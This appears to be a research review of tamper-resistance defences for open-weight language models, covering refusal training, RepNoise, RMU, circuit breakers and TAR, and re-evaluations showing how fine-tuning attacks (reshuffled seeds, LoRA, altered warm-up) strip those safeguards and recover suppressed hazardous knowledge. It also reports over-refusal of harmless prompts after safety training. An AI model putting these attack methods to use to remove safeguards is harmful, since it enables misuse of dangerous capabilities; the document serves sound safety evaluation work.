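# Tests of tamper-resistance defences for language models, and what their failures imply for research priorities

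## Safety training, fine-tuning and the case for putting security first

A tamper-resistance defence is a method of training a language model so that its safeguards stay in place when someone alters the model's weights. The weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others use closed deployment, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers only send text and receive replies. Both kinds of developer train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but a person who has the weights can train the refusal out at very little cost.

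Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, according to Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark that tests such defences against a range of attacks. They note that researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. Meanwhile, frontier open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months, and leading developers of closed models have warned that their own models may be crossing thresholds of dangerous capability.

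### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, one is drawn, and the process repeats. The model acquires this ability in pretraining on a very large body of text, along with whatever knowledge the text contains. It learns to refuse requests in later training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on harmful queries paired with refusals and it learns to imitate the refusals. Other methods use preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Some cheaper methods use ready-made pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

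Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, took three models straight from pretraining and fine-tuned each on about 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts (somewhat fewer for the preference method). Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of a set of harmful requests, some of them disguised. Imitation reduced that to 34.3% and the preference method to 1.2%. But the refusal rate on harmless prompts that merely sound alarming rose from 6.0% to 59.6% with imitation and to 34.4% with the preference method. Xue and colleagues attribute such over-refusal to the model learning to associate refusal with cues in the wording of the training queries, many of which also appear in innocent questions.

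Refusal training changes how a model answers far more than what it knows. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found post-training shifted a model's internal representation of refusal but left its representations of knowledge in place. An attacker who removes the refusal therefore does not need to teach the model about the forbidden subject.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen dataset, and the procedure is the same whether the data teach refusal or compliance. Each example consists of a prompt x and a desired answer y. With weights θ, the model gives each token of the answer some probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the loss adds up how improbable those tokens were:

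L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

The training program averages this loss over a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower it, and moves the weights slightly in those directions. Each such update is called a step, and the learning rate η sets its size. In the simplest version, the weights θ become θ − η∇L, where the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss increases with each weight. A run often begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero, because a large first update can destabilise training. The random seed is the number that determines the run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce noticeably different models.

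Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, so it needs far less memory.

An attacker can vary every one of these fine-tuning settings. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined one well-known defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Across six configurations, they held the learning rate and the number of steps constant and varied the batch size, the warm-up, the learning-rate schedule after warm-up, the dataset and the choice between full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA. A defence that withstands one combination of settings may fail under another.

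### Why a few steps can undo refusal

The best-known explanation concerns models that are now old. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, which they called shallow safety alignment. On a test of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. A refusal's opening words also reproduced most of the effect of safety training in a version of the same model that had none. That version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answers were forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

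They also compared the trained and untrained models token by token along harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The difference was large at the start and small afterwards. A little arithmetic shows how such a model can pass a safety test. The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

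π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₍>1₎ | x, h₁)

Training can reduce the probability that a model starts a harmful reply to zero without reducing the probability that it continues one already started, which can stay at one. The model then looks safe until something restores the harmful first token. Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful reply, and in reinforcement learning a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings for which it would lose reward.

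Fine-tuning also has its largest effect on the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, these tokens had the highest loss and hence the largest gradients, so the model's behaviour changed fastest where its safety training was concentrated. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, by which time the model had seen each example fewer than four times.

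Two further experiments tested whether the early tokens were responsible. In one, penalising changes to the first five tokens reduced the share of harmful answers after the same kind of attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. This is good evidence that the early tokens were responsible, but the penalty is a weak defence. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can impose it on customers, but someone with a private copy of the weights will leave it out. In the other experiment, the researchers trained the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Forcing five harmful tokens onto the start of an answer then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

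Later work has narrowed the claim somewhat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence covers only the models and attacks tested and does not establish one shallow structure in all aligned models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state, read at special marker tokens inserted into a harmful answer, separates harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer gets longer, even when the output does not reflect this distinction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to token-by-token generation, in which the model tends to stay consistent with the text already written. Nguyen and colleagues studied a different kind of depth, which is how refusal is distributed across the network's layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, training on written-out reasoning made the refusal signal build gradually through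 the layers, while the other two methods produced a peak in the middle. No method combined well-distributed refusal with undiminished general ability and easy correction by small edits. They tested the models with hostile prompts and interventions on activations, so their results do not measure resistance to fine-tuning.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and proposes spreading its effect over an assessment stage before the model decides whether to answer. The practical vulnerability has persisted since Llama 2. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. The most damaging attack on each model raised its harmful compliance score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, and left most of its general ability intact.

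### Safeguards in the weights and on the server

The effects of refusal training are stored in a model's weights, so any copy of the weights includes them. A developer with a closed model also filters what users send and what the model returns, monitors for patterns of abuse, and controls who has an account. These safeguards run as separate software on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights file.

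| Safeguard | Where it sits | Once someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Comes with the copy; the holder can fine-tune it away |
| Unlearning (training to remove particular knowledge) | In the weights | Comes with the copy; the holder can try to restore the knowledge |
| Data filtering (removing hazardous documents before training) | In the weights, as an absence | Comes with the copy; the holder can try to teach the missing material |
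| Filters on inputs and outputs | On the server | Gone |
| Monitoring and account controls | On the server | Gone |
| Limits on customers' fine-tuning | On the server | Gone |

Theft and publication have the same effect for this purpose, although a thief may keep the copy to himself. Neither can be reliably undone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites the International AI Safety Report's point that nobody can recall every copy of a model after its public release. The distinction between open and closed models is less clear when a closed developer sells fine-tuning as a service, because customers can then change a model's behaviour without holding its weights. Such a developer can still screen the training data, constrain the fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these defences require central control, and an open-weight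 model has only the defences its developer built in before release.

### Durability, threat models and the burglar's fifteen minutes

Qi, Wei and colleagues call a safeguard durable if attackers cannot remove it by changing the model's weights, or if doing so is significantly harder. Judging whether removal is "significantly harder" requires a threat model, which states what the attacker has, can do and wants. An attacker with open weights can fine-tune on any data, delete parts of the network, or combine methods, so an unqualified claim of durability covers all of these attacks.

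Qi, Wei and colleagues see a better example in how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. It doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. A comparable claim for a language model would specify the permitted kinds of modification and the attacker's budget in data and computing. Testers would then search the full range of attacks within those limits for one that works.

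Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful if a guard or the police can arrive in that time. But someone with a copy of a model's weights works in private, can start again from the untouched copy after every failure, and is limited only by the cost of computing. A claim that a model's weights can resist a certain amount of tampering is therefore useful only to the extent that something actually keeps attackers within that amount.

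Claims also differ in whose behaviour they cover. An average-case claim concerns ordinary users, who may remove safeguards by accident. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless dataset of conversation summaries, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. A defence that prevents this is useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. A worst-case claim is that no adversary within the threat model will succeed, so a single success refutes it. If nine attack settings fail and a tenth works, the defence does well on average, but an attacker can use the tenth. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the most damaging result for each model, along with an average over the malicious attacks, which gives some idea of how long an attacker might have to search.

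### Two measures: WMDP-Bio and StrongREJECT

How to score a model after an attack depends on the safeguard being tested. For safeguards meant to keep knowledge out of a model, the usual measure is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Each question has four choices, so guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, an open model of the time, scored 65.5%. The questions cover precursors to hazardous knowledge and closely related topics, because a public test of the hazardous knowledge itself would help people who want to misuse it. Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 more sensitive questions that they did not publish. Both before and after unlearning, the models scored about the same on these as on the public questions.

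A low score suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need, but a high score does not show that it could guide anyone through making a weapon, which takes reasoning over many steps. O'Brien and colleagues also found that models could answer 405 of the questions without seeing the question text, and kept a more robust set of 868.

For refusal the common measure is StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, among them violence, disinformation and illegal goods. A second language model grades each answer:

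score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse and earns a 4 for being specific and a 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Fluent nonsense scores near zero even though the model did not refuse. This matters for tampering because a clumsy attack can leave a model willing to answer but too damaged to be useful. Compared with human ratings on the 0-to-1 scale, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT grader overstated it by 0.01. The prompts are deliberately modest, though, and a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. A high score therefore shows that the model no longer refuses, but it is weak evidence that the model can help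 with the gravest harms.

### The security-first position

On the security-first view, a laboratory or public funder with limited money and staff should prioritise weight security and closed deployment, and use what remains for research on safety training that survives tampering. Weight security means the measures that protect a closed model's weights from theft or leaks. The argument is that server-side safeguards work only while the developer alone holds the weights, and that safeguards inside the weights have so far been easy to remove. The question here is whether the tests of tamper-resistance defences support that order of priorities.

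## How the tested defences are built

The tamper-resistance defences of 2024 build on a proposal to increase the computing power, data and skill needed to misuse a model. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) reviewed ways of limiting harmful uses of general-purpose models, including licences, access restrictions and technical safeguards, and concluded that none could prevent such uses alone. They proposed task blocking, a training method that makes a model hard to adapt to a harmful task while keeping it useful for its intended purpose. They presented the method as a supplement to access controls.

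Task blocking uses a method from meta-learning, in which a training program simulates later training and adjusts the starting weights according to the result. The usual goal of meta-learning is to find weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning give good results on a new task, but the goal in task blocking is to find weights from which fine-tuning on the harmful task gives bad results. If attack(θ) denotes the weights an attacker obtains by fine-tuning the released weights θ, the developer wants the loss on the harmful task to be high at attack(θ) and the loss on legitimate tasks to stay low at θ.

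Henderson and colleagues worked with BERT-style models, which read a text in both directions and are mostly used to classify it. In 2024 two groups tried to build similar defences for models that write text. One group altered the model's internal representations directly, and the other kept the simulated attacker from the earlier work.

### Representation noising

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation or representation, which the next layer uses as its input. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) starts from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves representations of harmful material in place. Its method, RepNoise, tries to destroy them before the model is released. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), groups RepNoise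 with defences that try to prevent harmful information from being recovered, rather than to make the model's outputs look safe.

The loss has three parts:

L_RepNoise = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

Here ℓ_stability is the ordinary training loss on harmless examples, and keeping it low preserves the model's other abilities. ℓ_ascent is the same kind of loss computed on harmful answers. It is subtracted, so training raises it and the model gets worse at producing those answers. ℓ_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve). The constants α and β weight the noise and ascent terms.

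Each harmful question appears twice in the training data, once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal or other safe answer. At each step the program computes ℓ_stability on the safe versions and runs the harmful versions through the model. At every layer it feeds the activations into the model's final output stage to measure how well they predict the harmful answer, and it compares the activations with freshly drawn noise. It skips the tokens that both versions share, so that the question itself does not turn into noise. It then averages over the layers, takes the logarithm of the ascent term (which would otherwise dominate the loss) and updates the model's weights. The published formula and algorithm attach α and β to opposite terms, so it is somewhat unclear which term was multiplied by the reported 1 and which by 0.001.

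The noise term has a justification in information theory. Let X be a harmful text, Z its representation inside the model, and Y the model's output. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much Z reveals about X. The model computes its output from Z alone, so the output cannot contain more information about the text than Z does:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

If a model's internal representation Z has the same noise distribution for every harmful text X, the mutual information I(X; Z) is zero, so Z contains no information about the text for the model to use. Raising the loss on harmful answers does not guarantee this, because the model can learn to predict badly in its last layers while its earlier layers still represent the text well.

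The inequality describes the model at release. Rosati and colleagues argue that fine-tuning cannot quickly restore what is missing. They approximate the probability that training leads from the defended weights to harmful ones, and argue that reducing I(X; Z) reduces that probability. The approximation leaves out the randomness of training and sets to zero a term that they concede might play a major role, so the case for resistance depends mostly on the experiments.

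In these tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails dataset, at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table gives some of the results.

| Defence | 1,000 examples, lowest learning rate | 10,000 examples, lowest learning rate | 10,000 examples, highest learning rate |
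|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Ascent term only | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Ascent and stability terms | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise (all three terms) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Without its noise term, RepNoise helped against the weakest attack but not against the strongest. Its success also depended on which layers it could change. When Rosati and colleagues froze the earliest layers during defence training, the defence failed completely, but freezing layers 20 to 31 instead made almost no difference.

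Qi, Wei and colleagues summarise the claim as over 90% refusal after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original paper's main results are average classifier scores, not refusal rates, and they range from 0.08 to 0.13 across six attacks. In these tests, the defender had trained on the same examples the attacker used. Withholding those examples from the defender made little difference, provided they came from the same dataset as the defender's training examples. The defence appeared to affect ordinary use only slightly. Scores on general benchmarks fell by at most two percentage points, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. But it became more evasive, fully answering 71% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

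Rosati and colleagues reported that their defence failed when they trained on 10,000 examples at nearly four times the highest learning rate in the main tests. The harmfulness score reached 0.74, level with an undefended model. A second pass through the data at the highest rate in the main tests could also break the defence. The outcome varied so much with the random seed that they did not report averages over seeds. At that rate, the defence withstood three passes with one seed but failed after a single pass with another.

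Changing the dataset did as much damage. Fine-tuning on 100 questions from HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful requests, gave a score of 0.74. After the researchers added 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defence training, the same attack scored 0.01. RepNoise thus protects against the kinds of examples its developer has collected, and Rosati and colleagues thought a defender's collection was unlikely to overlap much with an attacker's. When they trained the defence on BeaverTails and attacked with a set of toxic text continuations, the defended model was more toxic than the undefended one at the lowest learning rate (0.63 against 0.40).

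### RMU and circuit breakers

Unlearning methods apply a similar operation to a whole subject. The developer collects a forget set of text on the hazardous subject and a retain set of other text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, pushes the model's representations of the forget set towards random vectors while training the model to keep its performance on the retain set. A biology question then produces an internal state from which the model cannot work out the answer.

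Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which also go by the name of representation rerouting, have a different target. For a harmful input x, let h₀(x) be the representation in the original model and h(x) the one in the model under training. Training pushes the two towards being orthogonal, that is, at right angles:

cos(h, h₀) = (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖) → 0

The dot denotes the dot product of the two vectors, and the double bars denote their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. RMU moves the model's representation of harmful text to a random point, whereas circuit breakers only require it to move away from the direction that would have led the original model to answer.

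Neither circuit breakers nor RMU simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compared both with their own defence. They tested circuit breakers with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, combined with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a refusal. Before fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 1.4% of the time against circuit breakers and 14.7% against the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, the success rate rose to 84.8% with circuit breakers and 72.5% without, so good protection against prompts evidently did not predict protection against fine-tuning. RMU lowered the same model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 70.5% to 31.2%, but fine-tuning brought it back to 64.9% on average. RepNoise, tested on Llama-2-7B, did little better in these tests, with 74.5% of jailbreaks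 succeeding after fine-tuning.

### TAR's first stage

Tamirisa and colleagues named their defence TAR, for tampering attack resistance. It first installs a safeguard that need not resist tampering, and then hardens the model against simulated attacks. For hazardous knowledge the initial safeguard is Random Mapping, whose loss is:

L_RM = E[1 − |cos(h_θ(x), r(x))|] + L_LM(θ; D_retain)

E denotes an average over text x from the forget set, h_θ(x) is the representation of a token in a model with weights θ, and r(x) is a random vector chosen by hashing that token, so the same token always gets the same vector. The bracketed term is zero when the representation and the random vector point in the same or opposite directions. Training applies this term at every layer. L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the retain set D_retain, which keeps other abilities from degrading.

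Tamirisa and colleagues also tested each of the two stages on its own. General knowledge here means accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with the subjects close to biosecurity left out. The last column shows the average over 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with | General knowledge | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
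| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both stages (TAR) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random Mapping hides the knowledge from someone who only asks questions, and nearly all of the resistance to fine-tuning comes from the simulated attacks.

### One step of TAR's training loop

The hardening stage looks for weights θ that minimise:

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

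As before, attack(θ) stands for the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E now averages over a list of such attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, as measured on hazardous text D_TR. L_retain is low when the model keeps its general ability. It adds the ordinary loss on harmless text to a penalty for changing the representations of that text from what they were after Random Mapping. The two λ's are coefficients, set to 4 and 1 for biology.

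The program repeats an outer step 750 times. Each outer step contains a complete simulated attack, and the attack's updates make up the inner loop. In the biology case, an outer step runs as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of hazardous biology text that the simulated attackers never train on, and keeps it for measurement.
2. It picks an attacker from a list of six, which combines three choices of training data with two learning rates.
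3. The attacker fine-tunes the current weights for 64 steps, changing all of them.
4. At intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, the program computes L_TR on the batch from step 1, together with its gradient. Each of these points counts as an attack of a different length, so a single run stands in for many.
5. The program averages these gradients into one, g_TR, and goes back to the weights from before the attack.
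6. It draws a batch of harmless text and computes the gradient of L_retain, called g_retain.
7. It updates the original weights, with learning rate η: θ_new = θ − η(λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain).

Step 7 is an approximation, because it updates the original weights θ using g_TR, which was computed at the attacked weights. An exact calculation would trace how a small change in θ alters each of the attacker's 64 updates, which is impractical with billions of weights. TAR instead writes attack(θ) as θ + δ, where δ is the total change the attacker made, and treats δ as fixed. Any change to θ then shifts the attacked weights by the same amount, so the gradient is the same for both. The approximation ignores how the attacker's updates depend on the starting weights.

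Even with this shortcut, the method requires a lot of computing. The 750 outer steps contain 48,000 steps of simulated attack, and Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte A100 processors for a model of 8 billion parameters. They list the computing needed to scale up as a limitation. Simulating longer attacks made the defence resist attacks for longer in tests, so a more durable defence requires more computing.

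### Entropy for knowledge, preferences for refusal

Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious choice for L_TR, the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, which they attribute to Henderson and colleagues, but it worked badly. The attacker's loss has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training diverge. The model also learned a poor solution, in which the attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few steps and then dropped and stayed low, so a real attacker would have kept training past the rise.

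For hazardous knowledge they therefore used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over all V tokens in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability of token v. H is zero when one token has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log V, when every token is equally likely. TAR sets L_TR to −H, so minimising it favours starting weights that keep entropy high after the attack. Fine-tuning lowers the attacker's loss by concentrating probability on the correct token, which lowers entropy. With this objective, the simulated attackers eventually made no progress at any point in their 64 steps. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than one in a thousand for the correct token. The protection from LLMU, an older unlearning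 method, failed in under 20 steps.

Maximum entropy would be the wrong goal for refusal, since a model that refuses still has to write a sensible sentence. Here TAR borrows the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Let y⁺ be a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer to the same request x. With θ′ for the attacked weights and π_ref for the probabilities in the original model, the loss is:

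L_TR = −log σ( κ log[π_θ′(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − κ log[π_θ′(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant κ sets how strongly the comparison counts. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable an answer has become relative to the original model. The loss is small when the attacked model has shifted towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer.

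By the end of training, the model preferred refusals almost every time, at every point of the simulated attacks. The advantage was smaller on data not used in training. After five fine-tuning attacks with a different set of harmful conversations, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any fine-tuning, they succeeded more often against TAR (31.4%) than against the ordinary model (14.7%). TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 8.1 to 6.3. Qi, Wei and colleagues considered the refusal claim marginal and re-examined only the knowledge version.

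### The claims for TAR and their correction

In the preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues reported resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attackers. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who would not use a significant fraction of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch. They reduced the figure in the abstract from thousands of steps to hundreds in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025. The revised experiments used 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, with a default of 500 steps.

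Between the versions, the retain set, which should have held only harmless text, was found to contain much material from the forget set, so training had preserved some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress. Testers could therefore draw out this knowledge by rewording the prompt, without any fine-tuning. In October 2024 the developers released a replacement checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained weights) for the biology model, which was trained on cleaned data and no longer had this weakness.

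The other fault was in the tests. A software library had overridden the researchers' random seeds, so the test attacks used their data only in orders that had already been used to train the defence. With the seeds corrected, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000. The change from thousands of steps to hundreds is therefore a substantive correction.

The revised paper also reports that some attacks did well against TAR, whose resistance varied when the attacker used LoRA or some learning rates outside the range used in training. The simulated attackers in training had all used full-parameter fine-tuning, so TAR had not been trained against LoRA. Qi, Wei and colleagues point out that a LoRA attack had already largely broken TAR in the original results, though the paper did not stress this in its security claims. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that developers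 could patch such gaps one at a time, and they had already patched one. In an earlier version, an attack that used hazardous and harmless data in sequence restored WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7%. After they added a related attack to training, the figure was 29.7%. Someone had to find the attack before it could be patched, and RepNoise is also limited by the need to anticipate attacks.

TAR reduces general knowledge more than RepNoise does, with an average drop of 10.6 percentage points over the three hazardous subjects. Developers could choose a milder setting. With λ_TR at 1, the biology model scored 62.5% on general knowledge but 39.9% on WMDP-Bio after attack. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics texts raised the biology model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and left its WMDP-Bio accuracy near 30%.

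When the defence held, however, the attacked model had usually lost its general knowledge as well. Training on simulated attacks alone produced a model whose WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 47.3% to 35.5% after an attack. Part of TAR's protection is therefore that fine-tuning wrecks the model, much as the name "self-destructing" suggests. Tamirisa and colleagues find this acceptable because keeping the model usable is the attacker's problem, but they warn that an innocent user whose data include some forget-set material could ruin a model by accident. The damage also makes a low score after an attack harder to interpret, because it may mean only that this run damaged the model and that a different one would have recovered the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR raises an attacker's initial costs but can eventually be circumvented.

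## The re-evaluation of representation noising and TAR

Four months after the TAR preprint, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google released a re-evaluation of TAR and RepNoise, which appeared at ICLR in 2025. They chose these two defences because the developers of each had defined a threat model and said what would count as a failure, so there was a definite claim to test. They attacked the developers' released checkpoints, mostly used attacks that the developers said their defences could withstand, and checked with both groups that they had reproduced the methods correctly. Both threat models cover only fine-tuning, so the re-evaluation left out pruning (deleting parts of the network), although anyone with the weights could try it.

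The RepNoise checkpoint was a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For TAR, Qi and colleagues tested the biology safeguard on Llama-3-8B-Instruct because the developers had released only that one. At the developers' request, they mainly used the second biology checkpoint, which was trained on cleaned data.

### The same attack, run five times

The code that Rosati and colleagues used to test RepNoise presented the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order and always picked the most probable next token in the model's answers, so each attack had only one possible outcome. Qi and colleagues ran the tests five times with the same checkpoint, code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier, changing only the order of the examples, which they shuffled for each run. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at the two higher of the three original learning rates, the most damaging of the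 five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

They found the same problem with TAR. They repeated three attacks from the developers' tests, each with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text from the forget set. The attacks differed only in batch size and warm-up. Before fine-tuning, the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, no better than guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks recovered nothing and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs, all of these figures were plausible results, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, compared with 71% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

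The attack data had 6,046 examples, so each run of 1,000 steps at a batch size of 64 passed over all of them about ten times. The runs therefore used nearly the same text, and changing its order was enough to determine whether the defence held.

In an independent test for an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) reached the same conclusion. Zhang attacked TAR with full-parameter fine-tuning and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (a family of methods that includes LoRA). TAR resisted tampering better than models without safeguards did, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting conditions and failed from others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk because an attacker needs only one success.

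A little arithmetic shows how much repetition helps the attacker. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30%. A tester who runs the attack once will probably see it fail and may report that the defence works. An attacker who runs it five times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and ten runs raise this to 97%. The attacker can identify the successful copy with a short test on public questions. Even five failures in a row would not be very reassuring, because an attack that works 45% of the time will fail five times running in about one case in twenty.

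Repeating an attack also takes little compute. Qi and colleagues used one H100 processor for each attack on RepNoise and four for each attack on TAR, whereas building the TAR model had taken eight processors of the previous generation. They therefore recommend repeating every attack with different seeds and reporting the worst result for the defence, since a developer can't control which seeds an attacker uses.

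### Standard software in place of custom code

The RepNoise and TAR developers had each written their own fine-tuning programs for their tests. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. The attacks succeeded more consistently against RepNoise, and the defended model became as harmful as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR were also more consistent and generally more damaging.

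At least part of the difference for RepNoise probably comes from an error in the original attack code. An attacker wants to lower the loss on harmful answers, but the original code also computed the loss on the questions and on padding, the filler tokens that bring all the examples in a batch to the same length. Part of each update therefore trained the model to predict filler. An attacker using ordinary software would not have had this problem. The re-evaluation also changed how the model generated answers, sampling at random from the more probable tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

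Qi and colleagues found two further faults in the RepNoise tests. The data that Rosati and colleagues used to train the defence and to attack it contained 75.3% of the test questions. This overlap could have distorted the result in either direction, because both the defender and the attacker had trained on test questions. The dataset also contains questions with several answers and conflicting safety labels, which the original selection ignored. To check whether the overlap mattered, Qi and colleagues assembled 4,986 new attack examples and 699 test questions, with no overlap between them or with the defence's training data, but RepNoise still gave no significant protection.

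### Warm-up, LoRA and average results

One of the three repeated attacks on TAR warmed up the learning rate over 30 steps and then held it constant. Its results varied widely, and some runs failed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the learning rate gradually, without changing the data, batch size, number of steps or peak learning rate. The new attack consistently recovered most of the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy. They estimated that both attacks needed the same amount of computing, about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

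Switching from full-parameter fine-tuning to LoRA, with every other setting unchanged, also removed most of the protection, as it had in the developers' own tests. The published version of Tamirisa and colleagues' paper gives the result of each of their 26 attacks on the biology model, averaged over three seeds. Each attack lasted 500 steps.

| Attacks on TAR's biology model | WMDP-Bio accuracy after attack |
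|---|---|
| 18 attacks with various data and settings | 24% to 30% |
| 2 with a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) | 43% and 44% |
| 2 with a learning rate that falls and restarts in cycles | 53% and 52% |
| 2 with a learning rate well below those used to train the defence | 60% and 61% |
| 2 with LoRA | 68% and 62% |

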